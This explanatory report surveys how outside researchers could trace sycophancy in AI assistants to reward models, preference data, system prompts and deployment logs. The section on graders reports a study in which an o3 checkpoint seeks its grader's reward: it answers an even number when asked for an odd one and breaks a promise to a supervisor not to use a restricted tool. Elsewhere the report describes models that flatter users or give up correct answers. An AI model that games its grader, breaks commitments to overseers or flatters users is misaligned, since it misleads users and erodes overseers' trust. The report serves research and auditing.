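A judge's instructions can reward agreement without mentioning it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

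The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each value, they trained one small Llama model with a judge that favored it and another with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained to show the opposites and 37.9 percent for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.1 after 250. The judges' criteria stayed the same throughout, so reading them would have shown the direction of the effect but not its size.

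A judge can also do well in a fixed test and still work poorly in training, because the model keeps writing answers that the test didn't include. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a model trained with a judge specially trained for the task to one trained with an off-the-shelf judge. The first model's answers reached a quality rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, when the second model's answers were rated 542. A paired test would be more informative if it included answers the assistant wrote late in its training, but outsiders would need the developer's records or checkpoints to get them.

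### Recovering the reward from checkpoints

If an outsider can't query the reward models, two checkpoints may be a partial substitute. Rearranging the earlier formula for π gives the reward in terms of the model before and after training:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) directly, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the outsider subtracts one answer's reward from another's. DPO relies on the same cancellation to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

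Suppose β is 0.1. During training, the log-probability of a flattering answer rises from −46 to −40, and that of a correct answer falls from −44 to −45. The implied rewards, leaving out the shared term, are 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.7 corresponds to a 67 percent preference for flattery.

The change in behavior is much larger than that figure suggests. Before training, the model was about 7 times as likely to give the correct answer as the flattering one, but afterward it was about 148 times as likely to give the flattering one. A two-to-one preference among labelers can reverse a model's behavior almost completely if the penalty for moving away from the reference model is small.

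The calculation assumes that training reached the optimum, which real training only approximates. The outsider also needs the right reference model. If the developer kept updating the reference during training, or merged the final model with another, the formula gives a misleading result. β exists only if the developer used such a penalty. If there was a penalty but β is unknown, the outsider can still tell which answer the implied reward favors, but not by how much.

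Even when all the assumptions hold, the result is the total reward, not its parts. In the example with the thumbs reward, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 when both rewards have equal weight. A single reward that scored flattery slightly higher would produce the same lead and leave the same trace in the checkpoints. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by querying the separate rewards.

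An outsider with both kinds of access could learn more by comparing the results. If the thumbs reward strongly favored flattery but the implied total reward didn't, then either the other rewards had outweighed it or the model hadn't learned what the thumbs reward encouraged.

### When a model reasons about its grader

A model can also respond to what it believes a reward favors, whether or not the belief is true. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

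Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, opposes it. The other set reverses these preferences. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the measure:

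grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the grader opposes it

One test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

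In coding tests, the model also followed the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, while its responses to other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that the training made the model more reward-seeking. But the checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

An assistant that believes graders like praise might flatter users in situations where the reward model gives praise no advantage. Researchers using paired queries would find no pressure to flatter in those situations, even though training had produced the behavior. The model in Anthropic's auditing game similarly exploited supposed reward-model errors that it had never practiced exploiting.

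The contrastive method might help identify such cases. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. Researchers could try it on an assistant that flatters, to find out whether the assistant is trying to please the user or an imagined grader. They would need to fine-tune the assistant, which takes more access than prompting it.

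### Who can run these tests?

Anyone can test a public reward model. Fein and colleagues used models from Skywork, the Allen Institute for AI and OpenAssistant. Shapira and colleagues also used public models, and noted that deployed systems often use much larger and sometimes proprietary reward models.

It is unclear whether any major commercial developer lets outsiders query a reward model that it uses in production. Sharma and colleagues could test Claude 2's preference model because the study was Anthropic's own. Meg Tong, one of the lead authors, worked on the study as an independent researcher and assisted with the experiments that optimized answers against that model. But joining a developer's own study is different from choosing the questions and publishing the answers independently.

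Researchers who can't query a reward model may be able to rebuild it. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release its models' weights, its training software and recipes, and all the data it has the right to redistribute. NVIDIA trained its reward model from an openly available Qwen model, so a researcher with the preference data and the recipe could train a close copy and run paired tests on it. For ChatGPT or Claude, the researcher would first need the preference data.

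## What can training data, or a summary of it, show?

Developers can disclose training data in three levels of detail. They can release all of it, as the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo 3's post-training data. They can let outsiders search a sample, which is roughly what three teams had in Anthropic's auditing game. Or they can publish a prose summary of where the data came from, as the European Union's template and California's AB 2013 call for.

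Researchers who have the full data can read the examples, change them, and retrain a model. With a sample, they can look for a cause they already suspect, and with a summary, they depend on what the developer chose to describe. But for one cause of sycophancy in OLMo 3, one line in a summary would have been more useful than reading all the data.

### Capitulation learned from neutral answers

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues investigated why OLMo 3 gives in to objections more often after preference optimization. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time at its SFT checkpoint and 32 percent of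 the time at its DPO checkpoint.

The DPO data contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. In nearly half of them, the open model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked a better and a worse answer from answers by a pool of 23 open models.

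Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on each half separately. The GPT-judged pairs raised capitulation to 21 percent, and the delta-learning pairs raised it to 35 percent in the paper's text or 38 percent in its full results. When the researchers reversed the delta-learning labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, capitulation fell to 0.6 percent.

The explanation lies in what DPO can learn from such pairs. If model C wrote every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the labels only indicate which model wrote which answer. The reward that fits them best is:

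r(x, y) = log p_C(y|x) − log p_R(y|x)

An answer gets a high reward if Qwen3-32B is much more likely than Qwen3-0.6B to write it. On the test of objections, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6 percent. If the same reward applied there, giving in would get log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, while holding firm would get log(86.4/99.4), or about −0.1. But the training pairs contain no such conversations, so the habit of giving in may not carry over to the trained model.

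To find out whether it does, the researchers trained 15 models with different pairs of "teachers", the models that write the training answers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' rates (R² = 0.76). These are some of the results:

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Teachers' own capitulation (percent) | Trained model's capitulation (percent) |
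|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 and 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.3 and 0.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 and 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 and 5.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 and 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 and 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 and 13.6 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the trained model gives in far more often than either of its teachers. An outsider who knew only that Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen answers would probably have expected an improvement, since Qwen3-14B gives in less often than the SFT checkpoint.

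The ratio doesn't fully explain the results, however. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B capitulate about equally often, so which of them wrote the chosen answers should matter little, yet the two versions differ by 18 points. Preferring a larger model's answers may increase capitulation for some other reason, but size alone doesn't explain the results either. With the OLMo 2 teachers, capitulation was higher when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers.

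Reversing the labels also affected more than how often the model capitulated. The model scored 39 percent on the full set of exam questions, compared with 56 percent for the SFT checkpoint, partly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer. The experiment is still strong evidence that the direction of the preference matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a preference for standing firm.

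Tülu 3 provides another check. Its developers had GPT judge answers from a pool of models, and capitulation fell from 11 to 7 percent during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but used answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, capitulation rose to 27 percent.

These results all concern users who object without proposing another answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in about 97 percent of the time both before and after DPO. In Tülu 3, the Qwen answers lowered the rate from 71 to 60 percent. This may be why *Don't Blame The Preferences*, in which the user always named a wrong answer, found only a small rise in how often OLMo 3 gave in at the same stage. The experiments also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

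### What a reader of the data would miss

Someone who read OLMo 3's preference data looking for the cause would find almost nothing suspicious. Only 4 percent of the examples are conversations with several turns. Blank and colleagues searched these for users correcting the model and found 11 cases that concerned facts. In most of them, the user asked the model to add something it had missed, and both the preferred and the rejected answer did so.

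The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer in the dataset agreed with the user, without telling it which answers were chosen. It found agreement in 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time.

So a developer could truthfully write that its preference data contains no examples of capitulation and usually favors correcting the user. A reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the data discourages sycophancy. A reward model trained on the same labels might also pass a paired test for agreement with false claims, and outsiders who queried it would draw the same conclusion.

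Someone who looked only at the chosen answers would also miss much of the effect. When the researchers used those answers for ordinary SFT, capitulation rose to 21 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that use the contrast between good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

Removing the worst examples didn't help either. Blank and colleagues measured how the model's internal activity changed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, then looked for training pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. When the method's inventors tested it on a different unwanted behavior, filtering out 30,000 examples reduced that behavior by 63 percent. Here, removing 60,000 examples did not reduce capitulation. The dataset scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences* had pointed to SFT data instead, though the paper calls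 them suggestive and not causally definitive.

The filtering probably failed because the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs raised capitulation from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. It rose to 17.9 percent with 20,000 pairs, 27.3 percent with 50,000, and 31.1 percent with 75,000, about as high as in the original DPO checkpoint. An outsider who retrained a model on a sample of 10,000 pairs could therefore see a rise small enough to dismiss as chance.

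*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models misbehave after fine-tuning on examples that were acceptable in their original context. It also concludes that checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

The researchers still needed the full data to replace the answers, reverse the labels and train again. But they also needed to know which models had written the answers before they could decide what to change. Tülu 3's developers released their preference data without recording which model wrote each answer, so Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the teachers' ratio for the original dataset.

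### What a useful summary would contain

For OLMo 3, that line would be "Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones." Both models are public, so anyone could measure how often each one capitulates. If a developer uses an unreleased model as a teacher, outsiders can't run that test, so the summary would have to include its result.

A summary of post-training data meant to help with attribution should cover at least five subjects. The entries below are invented.

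| Subject | Example of an entry | Behavior it could help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of each side of the preference pairs | Model A wrote 80 percent of the chosen answers and model B 75 percent of the rejected ones. | OLMo 3's capitulation |
| Instructions to human raters and AI judges | If both answers are accurate, prefer the more supportive one. | A preference for warmth or agreement in the labels |
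| Amount and weight of user feedback | A model trained on 2 million thumbs clicks supplies 10 percent of the reward. | Flattery after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o |
| Reuse of earlier models' outputs | The previous release wrote 40 percent of the SFT answers. | Goblins in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality |
| Changes since the last version | The thumbs reward is new, and the rater instructions are unchanged. | A difference between two releases, such as GG and HH |

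Knowing the amount of user feedback helps researchers little unless they also know how heavily it was weighted in training and the scale of its scores. If the training data includes outputs from an older model, the summary should identify that model and the rewards used to train it, because the new model can inherit behavior from a reward that the developer has since dropped.

Changes to the training data since the last version are especially useful to know because they narrow the search. If one version flatters users more than the other, the sources they share can't explain the difference.

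A summary of this kind would suggest hypotheses, but it wouldn't show the size of any effect. Knowing the teachers would have given researchers reason to suspect delta learning in OLMo 3, but they needed retraining to confirm it. The Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B results show that a prediction from the teachers' rates can be quite inaccurate. Readers also have to trust the developer to describe its data accurately and completely.

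### Can outsiders detect data that a developer hasn't disclosed?

Outsiders might try to check a summary by testing the finished model. They could look for signs that the developer trained on particular examples, or try to identify the models that wrote the training answers.

Detecting whether a model was trained on a particular example works very poorly for post-training data. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained OLMo 3's base model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on more than 2.5 million examples, but held some examples back. They tested 12 detection methods, most of which rely on how predictable a text is to the model or how certain the model is when it writes. The best method averaged an AUROC of 0.529, where 0.5 is guessing. On general questions, it scored 0.618 for SFT data, 0.544 for preference data and 0.470 for reinforcement-learning prompts.

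Earlier tests looked more promising because they used less training data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, a common method scored 0.80, but with 100,000 examples it fell to 0.50. At full scale, comparing the trained model with its base model added at most 0.02 to the score.

Even this setup made detection easier than it would usually be in practice. The detectors had the complete text of every example and, in most cases, the probabilities the model gave to the words in it. Someone investigating a commercial assistant would seldom have either. However, for preference data the researchers scored only the chosen answer, so a method that also used the rejected answer might do better.

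A careless test of whether text was in the training data can also produce a convincing false positive. Zhang and colleagues compared coding examples with general questions, none of which they had used in training, and got an AUROC of 0.908. The method had only distinguished the two kinds of text.

Testing many examples together is more powerful than testing them one at a time. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared this run with the Allen Institute's original, which used the same data in the same order without the added documents.

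For documents inserted once, the model's predictions usually improved more for the inserted document than for the document paired with it. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unused documents, the standard comparison detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. At these rates, if 2 in 1,000 candidate documents were in the training data, more than 99 percent of the flagged documents would be false positives.

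With 13 matched pairs, by contrast, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the collection as a whole had been used in training, at the usual 5 percent significance level. After ordinary post-training, 89 percent of the average effect remained. But the test needs a very similar model that never trained on the documents. With only the published checkpoint from before mid-training, it needed 87 pairs.

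The test also needs unused documents of the same kind for comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. A developer could supply suitable comparisons by holding back a random part of each dataset. But Banaei and colleagues inserted documents during mid-training, and the much weaker results in *WildTrace* are a reason to doubt that 13 preference pairs would be enough.

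Identifying the teachers looks more promising. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace the words in a model's answers with their parts of speech and count the recurring sequences. They then check whether the model is unusually close to one of several candidate teachers. They tested 12 public models that had first learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and that other groups had then trained further, in most cases with reinforcement learning or similar methods. Using only the models' answers, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12.

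The signature can also persist when the base model changes. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested two models trained on GPT's answers, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and attributed both to GPT.

These methods still depend on a list of candidates, and an outsider can't include the real teacher if it is an unreleased model. Jang and colleagues let their method abstain when no candidate stands out, but they caution that an abstention doesn't prove that none of the candidates was a teacher. Related models may also write too similarly to tell apart, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that the ancestry of modern models is so entangled that the correct answer is often ambiguous.

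These results also don't show that an outsider could have found the cause of OLMo 3's capitulation. Jang and colleagues looked for the teachers that wrote SFT answers, not those that wrote the preferred and rejected answers in preference pairs. DPO may leave a similar trace of the preferred teacher, since the models that Blank and colleagues trained to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers picked up its verbose style. But the effect on capitulation also depends on which model wrote the rejected answers, and a method that looks for the closest candidate isn't designed to find a teacher that the model has learned not to resemble.

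## What can system prompts and deployment logs show?

The system prompt is the easiest cause to test because nobody has to train a model. The tester keeps the weights fixed, removes or rewrites the prompt, asks the same questions again and compares the answers. Deployment logs are much harder to get, but they cover real situations that a tester might never think to try.

### Removing an instruction

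Anyone can run this test on GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI employees noticed the habit in Codex, the company's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. Codex keeps a copy of its instructions on the user's computer, and OpenAI has published a command that copies them to a temporary file without any line containing "goblins", then starts Codex with that file.

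An outsider could give Codex several hundred tasks with the full instructions, repeat them with the shortened instructions, and count the mentions of creatures in each set of responses. The difference between the two counts is the effect of the deleted lines. Any goblins that still appear without those lines come from the weights or from the rest of the prompt, which the tester can also remove. Someone who tested only the ordinary product might see few goblins and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had fixed the training.

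Developers themselves test how individual lines of a system prompt affect a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited how much its coding agent wrote between steps and in its final answers. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of testing and released the instruction on April 16, 2026. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It said the instruction had lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line might be harmless in another prompt.

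A prompt's effect is hard to predict from its wording. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a prompt that described the model as yielding to social pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 22.6 to 38.6 percent. Another prompt, which described the model as "extremely sycophantic" and always agreeing with the user, raised the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

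Instructions against sycophancy have unpredictable effects too. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) reports that telling three open models to answer objectively increased the influence of the user's opinion by 8 to 29 percent. In *SyPS* (2026), asking for an independent assessment reduced sycophancy on two datasets, and rewording the request gave similar results. The studies used different wording and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an outside researcher who finds an instruction against sycophancy in a system prompt still has to test whether it works.

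A prompt can also produce the same behavior as training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on warmer versions of existing answers. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The researchers then gave two of the original models a system prompt asking for the same warmth. Errors rose again, by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated false beliefs, although the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Removing the prompt would distinguish the two causes, because only the fine-tuned models would stay warm.

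The test can overstate the prompt's role when training has changed how the model responds to it. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In an invented example, the model mentioned goblins in 1 of 10,000 answers without the prompt and 5 with it before this training, and in 10 and 50 afterward. Removing the prompt from the finished model eliminates 40 of the 50 mentions, so the prompt seems to account for 80 percent of them. But keeping the prompt and undoing the training would eliminate 45. The tester needs a checkpoint from before the training, as well as the prompt, to make this comparison.

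### Testing memory the same way

Memory also adds text to the model's input, so researchers can test its effects without changing the weights. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with the students' conversations, with a memory profile made from those conversations, and with neither. A judge model checked whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

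Memory profiles increased agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. They had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, though Llama agreed 25 percent more when it had the full conversations. Some of these increases may be unrelated to the user, because invented conversations also increased agreement by 15 percent in Llama and 9 percent in Gemini.

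Jain and colleagues found that the same kind of profile had a large effect on one model and no detectable effect on another, which is a reason to test each model separately.

### Which prompts can outsiders read?

Reading the system prompt is sometimes enough to find a likely cause of a behavior. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users looked at its system prompt, which xAI let them see, and found an instruction to do this. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder confirmed an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone.

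In May, Grok made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed another unauthorized change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompts had since appeared there, but that xAI had not clarified whether the same change explained Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust's death toll. A prompt published after an incident doesn't show what the prompt was during it. Since employees had twice changed Grok's instructions without permission, outsiders would also want evidence that the published text matches the prompt in use.

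Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, with their dates. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes an archive he built from them that shows what changed between versions. According to an automated summary in the archive, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking. A researcher could run Fable 5.1 through the API with and without those rules to test whether removing them made it more likely to prolong conversations.

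This would test only the published text, which is incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page as of late 2026, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, its answer included rules missing from the published prompt and mentioned further blocks on memory, past chats, search and files. A model's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, but Willison had earlier found that the published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Anthropic's published collection also doesn't include the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork.

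OpenAI published part of the Nerdy prompt in its goblin report, and Codex users can read its instructions on their own computers. For ChatGPT in April 2025, Willison had to rely on leaked prompts.

Even a complete prompt wouldn't show every product setting, such as which model the product had routed a question to or how long the developer had told that model to reason before answering.

### What logs add

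Such settings can make the product worse while the model stays the same. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Later that month, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It added the length limit in April. Each change affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline in the model.

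Anthropic's API was unaffected, so an outsider who compared it with Claude Code could have suspected that the problem was in Claude Code itself. To find the bug, an investigator would need logs of the software version and how long each session had been idle. Forgetfulness that appeared after March 26, mostly in sessions that users had left and resumed, would point to a change in how Claude Code handled old sessions.

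Logs with user reactions also show which answers people approve of. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart in the data they used to train Meta's reward model. This helps explain why the chatbots trained on that reward said "bye" more often. These chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without the reward. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, which the researchers could see only because they divided the live test by topic.

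### Random assignment and users' own choices

A plain comparison between people who chose a setting and everyone else mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of the setting on the people who chose it + difference that would have existed without it

Suppose Nerdy users see goblins in 40 of every 10,000 answers and other users in 5, a difference of 35. If the Nerdy users would have seen goblins in 15 with the default personality, because they ask more about fantasy games, the setting caused only 25 of that difference. Nobody can observe the 15 directly, since these users didn't have the default personality.

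An investigator can adjust only for differences the logs record, such as the topic. Random assignment solves this problem. If the developer gives the Nerdy personality to a random half of users, the two halves should ask about fantasy games equally often, apart from chance, and any difference in goblin mentions larger than chance would produce is an effect of the setting. An A/B test randomly assigns users to versions of a model in the same way.

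Han and colleagues report evidence from both ordinary logs and a live test. In the logs, a new user whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return, so this result can't show that a model designed to earn hearts would keep more users. They can attribute the rise in hearts in the live test to the weight on the heart reward, because they randomly assigned users to three versions that differed only in that weight.

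That test also shows how much data it takes to detect a change in a rare reaction. With a million prompts per version, the 9.7 percent rise at the middle weight was only barely statistically significant (p = 0.034). The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and each user may send many prompts. If each user sent 10, with a correlation of 0.1 between the same user's reactions, the margin of error would be about 38 percent larger. The 9.7 percent rise would then no longer be significant, though the 28 percent rise at the highest weight still would be.

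### What an A/B test leaves open

An A/B test measures only what the developer chooses to count. OpenAI's A/B tests of HH, the April 2025 update, looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI later acknowledged that these tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

If OpenAI kept the conversations, an investigator could still score them for flattery. The cleanest comparison would use only the first answer in each conversation, because later answers also depend on how users replied to the version they were given. It should also include answers that nobody rated. If flattery makes people more likely to rate an answer, the rated answers from the two versions may come from different kinds of users, even though OpenAI assigned the versions at random.

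This could establish that HH flattered people more than the version it replaced, and by how much, but not which part of the update was responsible, since everyone who got HH got all the changes. A developer can measure the effect of a prompt or memory setting by switching it on for a random half of the users of each version. To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, the developer would have to train another version without it, as Meta did with hearts.

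### When users approve of harmful answers

The largest published analysis of this kind is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations without showing the researchers the raw text. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common serious problem, but appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The assistant usually contributed by validating what the user said, and rarely by inventing something.

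The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. But users had rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

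High approval also doesn't show that approval shaped the model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an Anthropic preference model to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit such behavior. Choosing the highest-scoring answer didn't change the rate of harmful answers much. An investigator who had only the approval clicks might have blamed the reward for the behavior, even though it was close to neutral in this test.

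The share of rated conversations with these problems rose over the year to late 2025, particularly after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers decline to attribute the rise to the new models, partly because it was gradual and a new release should produce a sudden jump. More people were discussing personal subjects, but the problems also became more common within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Even with the full logs, Anthropic couldn't decide between these explanations, because it hadn't assigned the models at random.

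### What outsiders can use instead

The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations from chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI hosted on the website Hugging Face. People got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to share their conversations. The version that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyzes has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so it can't show anything about the 2025 updates to GPT-4o. A later version has 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only those from before September 2024, because later spikes in volume came largely from automated requests.

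WildChat's users are anonymous, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that they don't represent ChatGPT users as a whole. WildChat's users also knew others would see their conversations, so they may have avoided the personal subjects in which Anthropic found the most problems. Because they reached OpenAI's models through another website, the collection can't show the effects of ChatGPT's own prompt or memory.

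Other collections have different biases. The users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were comparing models, so they asked odd test questions more often, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out. *@GrokSet* (2026) collects public exchanges with Grok on X, along with their likes and reposts, which come from an audience that may enjoy seeing Grok contradict someone.

Donated chat histories come closer to a developer's logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 people, who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records. The records include dates and model names, and donors could add their ratings. The study couldn't have changed what people wrote, because they had these conversations before they knew about it. But the donors were paid volunteers with at least 100 conversations each, and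 nearly two thirds were under 35.

The researchers found that ChatGPT went from presenting itself as humanlike in about 30 percent of its messages around mid-2024 to 60 percent by the end. Users' tendency to treat it as human stayed fairly steady, so Karnam and colleagues attribute the change to the model. That is plausible, but some of the rise may come from a change in use, because people were also using ChatGPT more as a companion, and it was more humanlike in those conversations.

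Donated histories could provide better evidence about the April 2025 update, because OpenAI introduced it and withdrew it within days. If flattery rose after the update and fell after the rollback, a gradual change in users couldn't explain both. The 300 donors together averaged roughly 700 exchanges a day, so the weekend before OpenAI changed the prompt might supply about 1,400, which could be enough to detect a large rise. But other researchers would have to collect new donations, because Karnam and colleagues promised not to share theirs and to delete them within three years of finishing the project.

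Developers' aggregate reports cover far more people, but the developer chooses the categories. OpenAI's main usage study, as Karnam and colleagues describe it, sorts conversations into uses such as writing and practical guidance, which doesn't help trace flattery to a model version. Sharma, McCain and colleagues published the classification prompts behind their report, so another developer could classify its own logs the same way.

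User complaints are often the first evidence of a problem, as they were for the goblins and the April update. But Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints about Claude Code from normal variation, and its own tests didn't initially reproduce the faults. It said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. Complaints are less likely to expose sycophancy that people enjoy, because a user who believes the flattery has no reason to report it.

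## What access have developers granted voluntarily?

Developers decide who sees their checkpoints, reward models and logs. In 2026, several of the largest developers began to show internal materials to a few outside organizations. In September of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. So far, these evaluators have mostly studied catastrophic risks. An evaluator with the same access could investigate why an assistant flatters its users, if the access covers the relevant materials and the developer permits the investigation.

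### Two scales for describing access

A developer can promise "deep" or "appropriate" access without committing to much. To make such promises comparable, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
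| AL1 | Prompts and answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internal signals, such as word probabilities or hidden activations | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

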